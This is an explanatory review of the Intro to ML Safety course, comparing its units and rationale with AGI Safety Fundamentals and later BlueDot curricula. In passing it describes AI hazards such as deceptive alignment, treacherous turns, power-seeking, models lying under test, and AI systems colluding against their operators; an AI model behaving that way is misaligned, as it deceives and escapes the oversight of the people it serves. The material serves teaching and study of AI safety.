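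Under a more common definition, known as intent alignment, a system is aligned if it tries to do what people want. In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks preferred this to a looser usage, which he called "business alignment", in which a model is aligned if people like its outputs. People like clever answers and working code, so a company can make its model more aligned in this looser sense just by making it more capable.

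The course's definition of alignment differs from intent alignment when the user has harmful goals. A model that faithfully helps a poisoner has intent alignment, because it is trying to do what he wants, but it is misaligned under the course's definition if poisoning people is a wrong goal. Deciding whether a goal is wrong requires a standard other than the user's wishes, which helps explain why the unit included ethics. The Center for AI Safety left out the reference to wrong goals in its call for the spring 2023 programme, and the shorter definition could cover almost any dangerous property of a model.

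*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an engineer's review, says it is unclear where robustness ends and alignment begins. It asks why a model whose goals carry over reliably from training to the real world wouldn't be aligned. It suggests that the goals may have been wrong in training, in which case a robust model would reliably pursue the wrong goal. The distinction is sound, but the review's example of a simulated mouse that kept running to the corner where the cheese used to be could be classed as a failure of either robustness or alignment.

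### Honest models

A model is truthful if what it asserts is true, and honest if it asserts what it represents internally as true. If a model trained on an old atlas gives a country's former capital as the current one, it is honest but not truthful. If a model represents the right answer internally but gives a wrong one because the user seems to want it, it is dishonest.

Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted honest models because a system that can deceive people strategically could hide a plan until it was too late for anyone to stop it, whereas operators could ask an honest system about its plans. They also preferred honesty to truthfulness as a research goal. A model can become more truthful by becoming more accurate, better calibrated or more honest, and most ML research already aims to improve accuracy, so a researcher could present work that taught a model more facts as safety research.

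Measuring honesty requires finding out what a model represents as true without relying on its output. The reviewer therefore thought the lecture belonged with transparency, and a commenter agreed that it could have gone under monitoring. Those categories fit a lie detector, but Hendrycks and Mazeika also hoped that researchers would train models not to lie, which changes the model itself. The lecture's example of a language model that lied in a "Lie Inducing Environment" also puzzled the reviewer. Woodside replied that the paper was still under review and not yet public, so a student could not look up how the experiment worked.

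### Power aversion

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers or influence. An AI system with demanding goals therefore has a reason to gather power even if nobody asked it to, and people have a reason to build such systems because they are more useful. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested penalising agents for seeking power, or having another model predict how much power a task requires before the task begins.

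For either method, researchers first need a way to measure power. In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks considered defining it as the probability that an agent can achieve a wide variety of goals if it tries, but admitted that he didn't know how to measure this. He thought it more practical to look at how much an agent can change the wellbeing of others in a short time. He proposed a similar measure for deception. If an agent is about to do a, while another agent expects it to do something else, a′, one calculates

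P(other agent expects a′) − P(other agent expects a)

and treats a result above some threshold as evidence that the agent has left a false impression. For example, if a player in a strategy game is about to attack a neighbour who thinks peace 80% likely and an attack 10% likely, the result is 0.7.

Hendrycks was then about to release MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games in which his team had labelled resources, lies and harm to other characters. He reported that a penalty for acquiring power reduced an agent's influence over resources in the games without affecting its reward. But he said that ethical behaviour often lowers an agent's reward, and he expected researchers to improve this trade-off but not eliminate it.

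The reviewer asked when a model is "seeking power" rather than "doing its job". A program that runs a warehouse, for example, needs control over forklifts and stock. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted models to avoid gaining more power than necessary, so someone would have to decide how much power each task requires. The topic never became a full part of the course. A later syllabus lists slides for the lecture but no recording, and the reading list for one of the virtual programmes omits it and labels the whole unit "Control".

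### Machine ethics and the Jiminy Cricket games

The machine ethics lecture introduced the main ethical theories and then methods for getting models to apply them. TW123 and colleagues hoped that a model that understood several theories well could constrain the behaviour of other AI systems. One proposal was an automated moral parliament, in which sub-agents representing different moral views reach a decision together. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought this would make a system less likely to overlook something important by relying on a single theory, and that the parliament could ask people for help when it was uncertain. In the programming assignment, students used transparency tools to look for inconsistencies in language models trained on ethics.

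The lecture covered two benchmarks. ETHICS tests whether a model can judge short descriptions of situations, and Jiminy Cricket tests whether an agent behaves well while trying to win a game. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 text adventures that Infocom made in the 1980s. The player reads a description of a place, types a command such as "open door", and earns points for solving puzzles.

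A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelling every morally significant event. Each label records whether an act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is, from 1 to 3. Murder is a 3, theft a 2 and attempted theft a 1. The team labelled an act as bad if it had a bad aspect, even if the circumstances might justify it. They found that 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert solutions to the games were immoral, so an agent that learns only from points will learn to do some immoral things.

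The agent they tested, called CALM, had two parts. GPT-2, an early language model, suggested commands, and a second network learned how many points each command was likely to bring in the long run. This estimate is called a Q-value. The team then added what they called an artificial conscience, a language model trained on the everyday moral judgements in ETHICS. It read each proposed command as a sentence, such as "I steal the lamp.", and gave it a score for immorality. If the score exceeded a threshold τ, the program subtracted 10 from the Q-value:

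Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − 10 × [1 if immorality(a) > τ, otherwise 0]

Here c is the situation and a is the action. If stealing the lamp has a Q-value of 3 and opening the door has a Q-value of 2, the ordinary agent steals the lamp. The conscience lowers the value of stealing to −7, so the agent opens the door.

The team gave each agent two scores. Immorality adds up the seriousness of the agent's bad acts towards others in one episode, and completion is the share of available points it won. Because agents tend to get stuck early, the team also started them at four later stages of each game.

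| Player | Immorality per episode | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| CALM with the artificial conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| CALM with a conscience that reads the human labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert solution | 14.12 | 100% |

The conscience reduced immorality by 39% and hardly affected progress. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that the reduction was 64%, which does not match their tables but is close to the result of dividing the drop by the new figure instead of the old one. They also wrote that immorality fell in 23 of the 25 games, but the table shows 22. About half of the total reduction came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*. The conscience was not very accurate, scoring 63.4% on a hard set of moral questions. Results were much better with the human labels, which suggests that a more accurate conscience would have helped a lot.

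These figures come from language models that are now long out of date. No agent won even 4% of the points on average, so the experiment mostly measured the conduct of agents that played badly.

The reviewer could not see how either benchmark was more than "complicated pattern recognition" on labelled data. He added that many ML systems already act like utilitarians in that they maximise something, but they maximise their own reward, and nobody knew how to point them at what people care about. The experiment partly answers the first complaint, since recognising patterns was enough to change what the agent did. It supports his second point, because the conscience blocked the theft but the agent still learned to value stealing by the points it could bring, and would presumably steal the lamp if the block were removed.

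### Why forecasting, cyberdefence and cooperation counted as safety

The systemic safety unit covered ways to use AI to prepare the world for AI. One lecture, on decision-making, was mostly about forecasting. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that humanity has come closest to global catastrophe in moments such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, when leaders had to decide quickly and with little foresight. An AI system that forecast political events well, or pointed out inconsistencies in a leader's thinking, might prevent a rash decision. It might also protect people against highly persuasive AI.

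The reviewer found that the lecture repeated much of what he had already heard about calibration and never explained how better forecasts would make AI safer. The argument does leave out a step, since a forecast prevents a rash decision only if the decision-maker sees it in time and believes it.

Hendrycks and Mazeika gave several reasons for the lecture on cyberdefence. Thieves could copy a powerful model from a badly protected computer, hackers could take control of a model while it was running, and a large cyberattack on something like a power grid could start a conflict between major powers, which would then have more reason to build AI weapons. The reviewer wondered whether ML safety was supposed to protect people from misaligned AI or AI from criminals. Woodside replied that the two are connected, because a careful developer's model could end up with an irresponsible user. This is a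 good answer for theft, but the path from a cyberattack to an AI arms race has more steps, and Hendrycks and Mazeika did not estimate how likely any of them was.

They wanted clearly defensive research that would be hard to use for attacks, such as programs that detect intruders, and they excluded automated tools for breaking into systems. The course was less strict and covered fuzzing, which means feeding a program odd inputs until something breaks. Both attackers and defenders can use it to find security holes.

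The unit covered cooperation because a world with many AI systems could go badly even if each did what its owner wanted. The lecture used the stag hunt, an example from game theory. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if they both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes after a hare always gets 1, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. If both are hunting hares, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay stuck at 1 each although both would prefer 4. Countries or companies that would all be safer if everyone took precautions can get stuck in the same way. Hendrycks and Mazeika hoped that cooperative AI systems could help people and other AI systems escape such situations, and could act together to restrain a system that was seeking power.

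The reviewer saw the relevance of cooperation to disasters involving several AI systems, but doubted that AI would solve problems in game theory any better than economists do. The lecture acknowledged that cooperation also carries a risk of collusion. AI systems that are good at working together to restrain a rogue system may be equally good at colluding against their operators.

### Existential risk

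The last unit gave general arguments that AI might be an existential risk and then covered particular hazards. TW123 and colleagues listed the hazards in the table, and Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed most of the remedies, which were for the same or closely related dangers.

| Hazard | What could happen | Research that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | Somebody uses AI to design weapons or to carry out attacks | Cyberdefence, better decision-making, anomaly detection |
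| Proxy gaming | A system drives up a simple measure, such as time spent watching videos, at the expense of what people value | Adversarial robustness, anomaly detection, machine ethics |
| Treacherous turn | A system behaves well until people can no longer stop it, then changes its behaviour | Trojan detection, honest AI |
| Deceptive alignment | A system with the wrong goals plays along while people are watching, much as Volkswagen's engines cut their emissions only under test | Honest AI, transparency, anomaly detection |
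| Value lock-in | A powerful group uses AI to impose its values permanently, for example through surveillance and censorship | Machine ethics, cooperative AI |
| Persuasive AI | Personalised disinformation makes it hard for a society to agree on facts or make decisions | Honest AI, better decision-making |

Hendrycks and Mazeika called these hazards speculative and claimed only that research could make them less likely. They wrote that none of their research areas would solve the problem of weaponisation and that policy could help too.

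TW123 and colleagues explained that a course on a specialised topic typically leaves the topic's broader importance to the end, and a commenter on the review added that an early emphasis on existential risk might put off students who had come for the technical content. But the introductory lecture had already mentioned the hazards, so students knew from the start where the course was heading. In the final assignment, students looked back over the course and were encouraged to evaluate the arguments about AI safety for themselves. TW123 and colleagues did not explain this choice, but it suited a course for people who might not accept those arguments. It also suited the evidence, as Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that opinions on existential risk from AI "fall across the spectrum" and cited estimates below 10% for the next hundred years.

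The reviewer thought the unit gave students too little to evaluate. He had hoped to see the steps by which today's ML systems might lead to a catastrophe, and how the methods in the course would interrupt them. Instead, he found a recap of earlier topics and opinions from famous people. Weaponised AI was the most concrete case, and he could not tell how deceptive or persuasive AI would become an existential risk. He conceded that a very specific story can mislead, because people think of a simple fix for it and consider the problem solved. Woodside replied that the unit was unfinished and should be complete by the end of the autumn. In the comments, the reviewer suggested it might be better to drop the existential risk material than to quote famous people without engaging with the arguments.

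His complaint matters more for this course than for most, because a student who has learned to detect anomalies in photographs needs some explanation of how that skill relates to human extinction before judging the argument. The later syllabus does include one more lecture of this kind, arguing that natural selection might favour AI systems over humans.

### Capabilities externalities

The last unit also taught students to choose research projects that keep capabilities externalities as small as possible. These are side effects of safety research that make AI systems more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that general intelligence can make a system safer or more dangerous. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but it can do more harm if its goals are bad or the wrong person controls it.

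*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts that the course drew on, made minimal capabilities externalities one of its three pillars. It also argues that safety research that advances capabilities is not safe to hand to a large community. If a third of all ML researchers had moved to safety, as Hendrycks wanted, even a small contribution to capabilities from each of them would have added up.

Suppose, for example, that image classifiers with 70% accuracy typically reach an AUROC of 0.80 at detecting anomalies, and those with 80% accuracy reach 0.85. A researcher could raise the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85 by training a larger model and announce progress in safety, but anyone who built a larger model would have got the same result. A new method that raises the AUROC to 0.85 while accuracy stays at 70% improves safety beyond what would have happened anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore asked researchers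 to report each method's effect on both a safety metric and a measure of general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet or the score in Atari games.

They also designed an "x-risk sheet", a 15-item questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own papers. In one item, researchers describe how their work could speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer. In another, they say whether the skill they are working on correlates with general cognitive ability or education among people. If it does, work on that skill is more likely to make a model smarter in general.

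Hendrycks and Mazeika answered the objection that some safety problems can be studied only in more capable systems by saying that there were plenty of other problems to work on, and that the rest of the ML community would improve capabilities anyway. They were also unconvinced that a well-meaning lab should race ahead of its competitors, because they doubted that anyone could keep a large lead. Their rule is modest, since it only asks safety researchers not to speed AI up and would not slow it down while the rest of the community kept advancing capabilities.

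The reviewer approved of the rule but thought the course broke it, because he saw a classifier that withstands adversarial examples as simply a better classifier. Woodside answered that adversarial robustness and general capabilities are "anticorrelated", because robust models tend to be less accurate on ordinary inputs. He gave no figures, but if he was right, this answers the objection for adversarial robustness. It would also make robust models harder to get adopted. A question on the x-risk sheet is whether a method trades off strongly against general capabilities or economic usefulness, and Hendrycks and Mazeika treated such a trade-off as evidence that companies would not adopt the method unless regulation forced them to.

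The reply does not apply to the whole robustness unit. The Center for AI Safety listed pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general dataset, among the course's methods for improving robustness. Hendrycks and Mazeika used pretraining as an example of a capabilities advance that happens to help safety.

It also doesn't cover anomaly detection, which Woodside conceded was "a bit more correlated" with general capabilities. The reviewer had asked why AUROC should count as a safety metric and ImageNet accuracy as a capabilities metric. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted the two against each other and found that they tend to rise together, but some methods improve detection without a matching gain in accuracy. Calling a metric a safety metric therefore doesn't show much about whether a method improves safety without also improving capabilities, so each method has to be tested separately.

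Other topics are easier to separate from general capabilities. Hendrycks pointed out in *Surveying Safety Research Directions* that a better trojan detector doesn't make a model better at writing code. The artificial conscience barely affected the agent's progress in the Jiminy Cricket games. Forecasting is the hardest topic to defend because the x-risk sheet lists "general prediction" as a capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika called their work on decision-making tentative for this reason, and wrote that the area would be less fruitful for safety if its side effects proved hard to avoid.

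## How the course differed from AGI Safety Fundamentals

When Hendrycks released his course, a student who wanted guided study of AI safety could already apply to AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF). Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote its curriculum. A team in Cambridge ran the reading groups, first as part of Effective Altruism Cambridge and later as BlueDot Impact.

AGISF was growing quickly. Its 2021 round had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators. In 2022, 450 people applied and 342 received offers, at a cost of roughly £440 a student, according to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*. Nobody knows how many of the 342 stayed to the end, because the organisers kept no reliable record of attendance. An adaptation run by student groups at Harvard and MIT gives some idea of the dropout rate in a free reading group. About 130 people enrolled in its 13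 groups, and about 60 were still attending at the time of the report, *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*.

### AGISF week by week

In late 2022, Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* described a programme in which the organisers put participants into groups of four to six people with similar knowledge of ML and safety. Each group met a facilitator for an hour and a half every week, after about two hours of preparation.

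- Week 0, which was optional, introduced neural networks and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does) through a lecture and group exercises.
- Week 1 was about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and when it might arrive. One reading estimated how much computing power it would take to train a network as large as a human brain, and concluded that this would probably be feasible within four decades.
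- Week 2 covered the ways a system could end up with the wrong goals. A programmer may reward the wrong thing, or may reward the right thing and still get a system that learns a different goal. Students also read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives an AGI a reason to seek power.
- Week 3 asked how such a system could cause a catastrophe. In one reading AI progress speeds up abruptly because AI systems improve themselves, and in another things go wrong before that happens.
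- Week 4 turned to training on human data, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a system's behaviour and their judgements determine its reward.
- Week 5 dealt with tasks too complex for a person to judge. Researchers can break such a task into parts that people can check, or have two AI systems debate the answer in front of a human judge.
- Week 6 was on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.
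- Week 7 combined AI governance, careers and agent foundations, a mathematical line of research on how an AI system should reason about a world of which it is itself a part.
- Week 8 took place four weeks later, when participants presented a project on which they had spent at least ten hours.

Every week students also chose an exercise. In week 2, for example, they could describe what it would look like for a large language model to learn a goal that causes unwanted behavior in new situations, and how they would test for it. Some exercises had no settled answer. Ngo also expected students to find parts of the readings confusing, and the group meetings were meant to clear those parts up.

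### The two courses compared

The table compares Ngo's late-2022 curriculum with the version of Intro to ML Safety that CAIS offered in spring 2023, as described in *Skill up in ML for AI safety*.

| | AGISF | Intro to ML Safety |
|---|---|---|
| View of existential risk | Students need not accept it, but spend the first three weeks on the arguments | Students may care only about the technical problems, and most of the arguments come at the end |
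| Prerequisites | Basic statistics and mathematical notation, no ML | Deep learning, calculus with several variables, and either linear algebra or statistics |
| Topics | AGI, misaligned goals, human feedback, task decomposition, interpretability, governance | Hazard analysis, robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety, existential risk |
| Weekly work | About 2 hours of reading and an exercise, then 1.5 hours of discussion | About 1 hour of lectures, 1–2 hours of reading, 1–2 hours of assignments and 1 hour of discussion |
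| What a graduate can do | Explain and question the main arguments and research agendas | Read ML safety papers and implement some standard methods |

The last row gives what each course trained people to do. It isn't a measured result.

The weekly work differed less than one might expect between a reading group and a university course. Both courses held a weekly discussion, which a teaching assistant led at CAIS. But CAIS also required students to watch lectures and hand in homework that tested their understanding, while the organisers of AGISF could not tell who had done the reading. At five hours a week for eight weeks, the CAIS course came to 40 hours. Reynolds, a participant in AGISF, put the whole of that course at about 30 hours, including the project, in the notes *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*.

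Intro to ML Safety required much more technical background than AGISF. A philosophy student who could read a graph could join AGISF in week 1, but would have needed a deep learning course before starting Intro to ML Safety. CAIS recognised this problem in its 2022 summer programme, where students spent five weeks on machine learning and deep learning before they reached the safety material, according to *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*. Ngo's follow-up to AGISF assumed similar knowledge, since students were expected to have taken courses in both deep learning and reinforcement learning. *Alignment 201 curriculum* (Ngo, 2022) presented this follow-up course as a way to understand current research discussions.

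### Did the syllabuses overlap?

CAIS told applicants that Intro to ML Safety "does not overlap much with AGISF" and that people who had taken AGISF would still get a lot out of it. CAIS had a reason to say this because it was recruiting, but the two syllabuses mostly support the claim.

Apart from the introduction and the last unit, Hendrycks's course had fifteen lecture topics at launch. Three of them (transparency, emergent behaviour and cooperation) have close counterparts in Ngo's core readings. Even on those topics, students learned different things. Hendrycks gave transparency one lecture, while Ngo gave interpretability a week, with readings on how networks build complex features out of simple ones, how to edit a fact stored in a language model, and how the program AlphaZero came to represent human chess concepts.

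Ngo's core readings did not cover hazard analysis, anomaly detection, calibration, trojans, machine ethics or cyberdefence. He listed *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* only as further reading for week 3, noting that the first "focuses more on links to mainstream ML". Hendrycks's course had no lecture on RLHF, debate, agent foundations or AI governance.

The claim is weakest for the unit on existential risk. Someone who had finished AGISF would already have studied proxy gaming, the treacherous turn and deceptive alignment, under these or other names, and probably in more depth. The engineer who reviewed Hendrycks's course found this part thin. His example of the simulated mouse and the cheese comes from one of Ngo's core readings for week 2.

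RLHF is the most surprising omission, since OpenAI was already using it to make language models follow instructions. The likely reason is the rule about capabilities externalities. In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside objected to research on task preferences, such as which of two summaries a person likes better, partly because people prefer smarter models. They also thought preferences about book summaries were less fundamental than values such as wellbeing, and less likely to stay relevant if the world changed a great deal. Ngo, by contrast, made OpenAI's work on summarising books with human feedback a core reading for week 5. Students who took only one of the courses would not have learned about this disagreement over what safety research should be.

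### Woodside's comparison with MLAB

Students who wanted technical training could also take the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), an engineering course run by Redwood Research. In a comment on the call for the spring programme, a reader who often advised people on learning ML asked when someone should choose Intro to ML Safety over another course. Woodside, who had helped design Intro to ML Safety and had run its summer programme, answered.

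He recommended AGISF for knowledge of many conceptual research directions, and MLAB for engineering skills in PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. Intro to ML Safety was for people who wanted to know the frontier of ML safety research and learn to read its papers. He thought the three courses overlapped a little and that anyone who had done one would learn something from the others. He said he had taken AGISF a long time before and had never taken MLAB.

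By his account, a graduate of Intro to ML Safety would have implemented an adversarial attack and a few detectors, but would have had far less practice building models than an MLAB graduate. A graduate who hoped to work as an engineer at a safety laboratory would still have had a lot to learn.

### The case for starting from machine learning

TW123 and colleagues had complained that existing courses left out empirical research, did not follow the university format and mostly assumed that students were unusually open to the idea of existential risk. These complaints are not equally true of Ngo's syllabus.

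They were right that AGISF did not train people to do empirical research. Ngo wrote that the curriculum did not aim to teach programming or ML, and he sent readers who wanted those skills elsewhere. But students read a good deal about experiments, especially in weeks 4 to 6, and the share of such readings was rising. At the end of 2021, Ngo used a largely theoretical paper to teach how a system can learn the wrong goal. A year later, he assigned reading about experiments on game-playing agents instead. Participants could also choose to reimplement an ML paper as their final project.

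TW123 and colleagues wanted lectures and assignments so that universities would find the course easier to adopt. This is plausible for a professor who has to give marks. Students, however, found AGISF easy to adopt because it required little. The groups at Harvard and MIT only had to find rooms and discussion leaders with some research experience.

Ngo didn't ask students to agree that AI poses an existential risk. In one discussion prompt, he compares AGI to the arrival of technologically superior aliens and asks how persuasive students find the comparison. In another, he asks for the most plausible ways AGI might never transform the world. But an ML researcher who considered the subject science fiction would have had to spend three weeks on it before learning a technique, and probably would not have applied.

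Woodside and Hendrycks explained why they wanted to recruit from the ML community in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, their 2022 series of forum posts. They thought the community had the best record of solving technical problems in AI, despite its flawed conferences and obsession with citations. Once someone has made a goal measurable, thousands of people compete to improve the score. But hardly any of them worked on safety. Hendrycks went through the papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading ML conference, by hand and judged that about 2% had to do with safety. He and Woodside wanted more than 30%. They did not think theoretical safety research could absorb so many people, because its researchers were still arguing about what their questions were.

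They also argued that researchers stay useful for longer than methods do. ML goes through what they called tsunamis, when a new technique makes most earlier work irrelevant, as deep learning did to much of computer vision. Somebody worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a method still useful in 2022. But if more researchers had taken up safety in 2009, there would have been more professors in 2022 to train students in it. This is a strong argument for field-building and a partial answer to the complaint that the course's methods won't work on advanced AI. Even if they don't, the people who learned them may still be around to work on whatever replaces them. It is a weaker argument for teaching those particular methods, since an understanding of why AI might be dangerous would also remain useful after a tsunami.

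Another of their arguments fits the course less well. They showed that research success is very unequal, with the top 1% of people who had led a paper at a top conference between 2016 and 2020 receiving 35.5% of the citations to such papers. They added that great ability in one area rarely carries over to another, so safety needed people who were already good at deep learning. If so, persuading a few dozen leading researchers might do more than teaching hundreds of undergraduates, and leading researchers do not sign up for eight-week courses with homework. One could reply that nobody knows which undergraduates will be in the top 1% ten years later, and that they are easier to interest before they have chosen a subject.

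The argument for leaving existential risk until last was based on how ML researchers would react. Woodside and Hendrycks wrote that "safety" and "value alignment" were "generally toxic words" in the field, whereas robustness and uncertainty were respectable. They said they based this mainly on Hendrycks's own experience.

The pilot study *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, by Vael Gates and Collin Burns, provides some independent evidence. Gates and Burns showed eight introductions to AI safety to 28 researchers picked at random from those with papers at three leading ML conferences. The participants rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces by ML researchers. A series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, Hendrycks's supervisor and co-author, came first. Ajeya Cotra's essay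 on why alignment could be hard and Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI, both popular among effective altruists, came last. In their comments, participants complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

The sample was small, and the participants knew who had written each piece, which matters if people defer to researchers in their own field. One of the eight pieces was a talk by Gates. But the result is what Hendrycks would have predicted. It also supports AGISF's reading list more than one might expect, because Ngo had made Steinhardt's posts core readings and Cotra's and Carlsmith's work optional.

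### The case for starting from the concepts

The pilot measured whether researchers liked the material, but not what they would go on to work on. The two least popular pieces were also the most direct about existential risk. A commenter on the study warned that gentler introductions might win over more people but might also lead them to topics that are "less relevant for existential safety".

Suppose a doctoral student learns about anomaly detection from the course and raises the best score on a public benchmark from 0.85 to 0.90. The work is sound, a conference accepts it, and the student is now considered a safety researcher. Whether the work makes a catastrophe less likely depends on how advanced AI systems would fail, which the student can't learn from the benchmark. If a system recognises its situation but pursues the wrong goal, a detector of unusual photographs may be of little help.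 A student who had started with AGISF would at least have known to ask how advanced systems might fail.

*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, written by an engineer who had taken the course, sets out the fullest published version of this objection. He found many approaches that were "useful in some specific settings" but could not see how they would scale to more powerful systems. He asked the course's makers to state the problem they were trying to solve, explain how each technique would help with it and say which issues were most pressing. He still thought the course could reduce risks and give others more time to work on the "hard problem" of aligning a superintelligent system.

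Woodside rejected this way of dividing the work. He replied that the course's creators do not believe in a single hard problem, because "there are many hard problems that need to be iteratively worked on". If he is right, measurable progress on any of these problems matters, but if there is one central difficulty, such as a system clever enough to exploit any small flaw in its goals, progress on the rest may count for little. Much of the dispute over the two courses is about whether such a central difficulty exists.

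*Pragmatic AI Safety* gives a more detailed defence of working on simplified problems. Researchers commonly study "microcosms", simple problems that resemble a harder one, as a wind tunnel resembles a bicycle race. The paper gives the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers use it because a method that does well on it usually does well on other tasks too, and few of them care about telling cats from dogs for its own sake. Woodside and Hendrycks acknowledged that some simplified problems leave out too much to be a good guide.

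It is hard to tell good microcosms from bad ones. Anyone could test whether a method that worked on ImageNet also worked on the other tasks, but nobody can yet try a safety method on a system far more capable than today's. Judging whether a benchmark is a good microcosm of that situation requires reasoning about what such a system would be like, and AGISF gave students practice in this. Ngo acknowledged that this reasoning provides little certainty. When he introduced task decomposition and debate, he told students that these techniques had less experimental support than most ML methods but that there were better reasons to think they would scale to AGI, and that "we don't yet have techniques with both of these properties".

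Hendrycks and Woodside had written much of what the engineer asked for, but they put it in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, not in the lectures. *Open Problems* explains how each research area bears on existential risk, rates it for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and lists the objections to it. On honesty, for example, it reports the criticism that researchers goad models into lying in contrived situations instead of studying lies that arise naturally. It also mentions that selecting for models that are both honest and powerful might produce ones that seek the upper hand without representing that they do.

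TW123 and colleagues recommended moral philosophy research by AI systems even though they gave it the lowest rating for tractability, along with the highest for importance. This also counts against the charge that they cared only about tractable problems. Tractability counted for more in the course itself, where they left out areas that did not yet have an empirical ML component and postponed the lecture on power aversion.

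A commenter on the engineer's review suspected that they had kept the two apart on purpose, to avoid putting off students who had come for the technical content. The commenter did not believe that students had to accept the arguments about existential risk before working on the problems, but thought that these students might assume so. They might also stop recommending the course, so fewer people would encounter the arguments at all.

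This is a good defence as long as somebody else chooses the problems. A student who joins Hendrycks's research group can improve a trojan detector without any view on deceptive AI, because Hendrycks has one. If that student is running a research group ten years later, they will have to choose the problems themselves. The final unit and its reflection assignment were the course's only real preparation for that. It made sense for anyone with 70 hours to spare to take both courses, and the makers of Intro to ML Safety said as much when they called AGISF the best conceptual overview. Which course to take first mattered mainly for people who would stop after one, and a sceptical ML researcher was much more likely to finish Hendrycks's.

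### What AGISF became

For the February 2023 round, AGISF kept its name, but its team now ran it under a new project called BlueDot Impact. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* describes a familiar programme of eight weeks of reading and small-group discussion, at about four hours a week, followed by four weeks for a project. BlueDot Impact later criticised its 2022 teaching, calling the curriculum a static list of resources with a few open-ended discussion prompts. It has since added harder exercises before each session, started recording attendance, and disbanded groups where too few people turned up.

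The curriculum has since moved somewhat closer to ML practice. In autumn 2025 TAISI, an AI safety group in Toronto, used a near-copy of BlueDot's alignment curriculum. This version opened with large language models and spent one week on the basic ideas of alignment, whereas Ngo's had spent three weeks on AGI, goals and threats. RLHF, interpretability and the supervision of tasks too hard for people to check each had a week. Robustness, which had no week of its own in Ngo's curriculum, now shared one with unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model) and control (precautions meant to work even if a model is misaligned). Agent foundations no longer appeared in the weekly titles. The newer syllabus therefore overlaps somewhat more with Hendrycks's, though hazard analysis, machine ethics and forecasting are still missing from its weekly titles.

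The clearer change is that students now run experiments. By 2026 BlueDot Impact offered a five-week Technical AI Safety Project sprint and had given out 77 small grants totalling over $50,000, mostly for computing costs of a few hundred dollars at a time. In the January 2026 sprint, Ivan Wiryadi took simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to recognise high-stakes conversations, and tested whether they still worked in Indonesian, a language missing from their training data. With one model, the average AUROC fell only from 0.905 to 0.896. Performance fell far more, by between 6% and 13%, when the classifiers were applied to realistic conversations instead of the artificial ones used in training. The project would have fit in Hendrycks's monitoring unit, which used the same measure. Tristan von Busch studied a model that reasons internally without writing out its steps,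 and found that its intermediate states sometimes shifted from a wrong answer to the right one.

BlueDot, however, has not adopted the ML-native framing. Its main entry course in 2026 was AGI Strategy, which covers what advanced AI can do, what drives progress, what the risks are and who controls development. BlueDot rejected more than half of the applicants and looked for people already taking action on AI risk. It sent anyone who had not yet thought seriously about the subject to a two-hour introduction first. Hendrycks designed his course for ML students who were curious about robustness but unmoved by talk of AGI, and such a student would have been a poor fit for AGI Strategy.

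The older format is still in use. MAIA, the AI safety group at MIT, offered an eight-week summer reading group (*AI Safety Fundamentals*, 2026) with small sections, teaching assistants and no work between meetings. After a self-paced introduction to ML, it starts with forecasts of AGI and moves on to misaligned goals, much as Ngo's curriculum did.

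## Running the course with students

Some people studied the free Intro to ML Safety materials alone. Others joined ML Safety Scholars (MLSS), a paid summer programme that CAIS ran in 2022, or one of the eight-week virtual programmes that CAIS offered from that autumn. The three groups had largely the same lectures but differed in how much help they got, how many hours they put in and whether anyone checked their work.

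### Studying alone

People studying alone could use Hendrycks's recorded lectures, the slides, readings and assignments, and written notes for some lectures. When TW123 and colleagues announced the course, they called it "still very much in beta" and promised improvements over the following year, partly based on feedback from MLSS students. According to Longterm Wiki, the materials were still online in March 2026.

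An engineer took the course outside CAIS's programmes and wrote about it in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. One of the course's makers answered many of his questions, but most people who got stuck would have had to search for the answer themselves. Woodside, who managed MLSS and wrote a long retrospective on it, thought searching could be slow and demotivating, and that it was very hard to keep going without deadlines. Many students also couldn't spend a summer studying without an income, and self-study is hard to put on a CV. Because the materials were free to everyone, he reasoned that MLSS had to help with these problems to be worth running.

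CAIS does not appear to have published any count of people who finished the course alone.

### The summer programme

MLSS was for undergraduates and people about to start a degree. Applicants needed calculus, some programming, and either linear algebra or statistics, but no ML. CAIS planned nine weeks, but the programme took ten.

- Weeks 1 and 2 covered machine learning, with lectures and exercises from an MIT course.
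- Weeks 3 to 5 covered deep learning, mostly with a University of Michigan course, plus lectures from New York University on language.
- Weeks 6 to 8 covered ML safety, with Hendrycks's course.
- Weeks 9 and 10 were for an optional final project.

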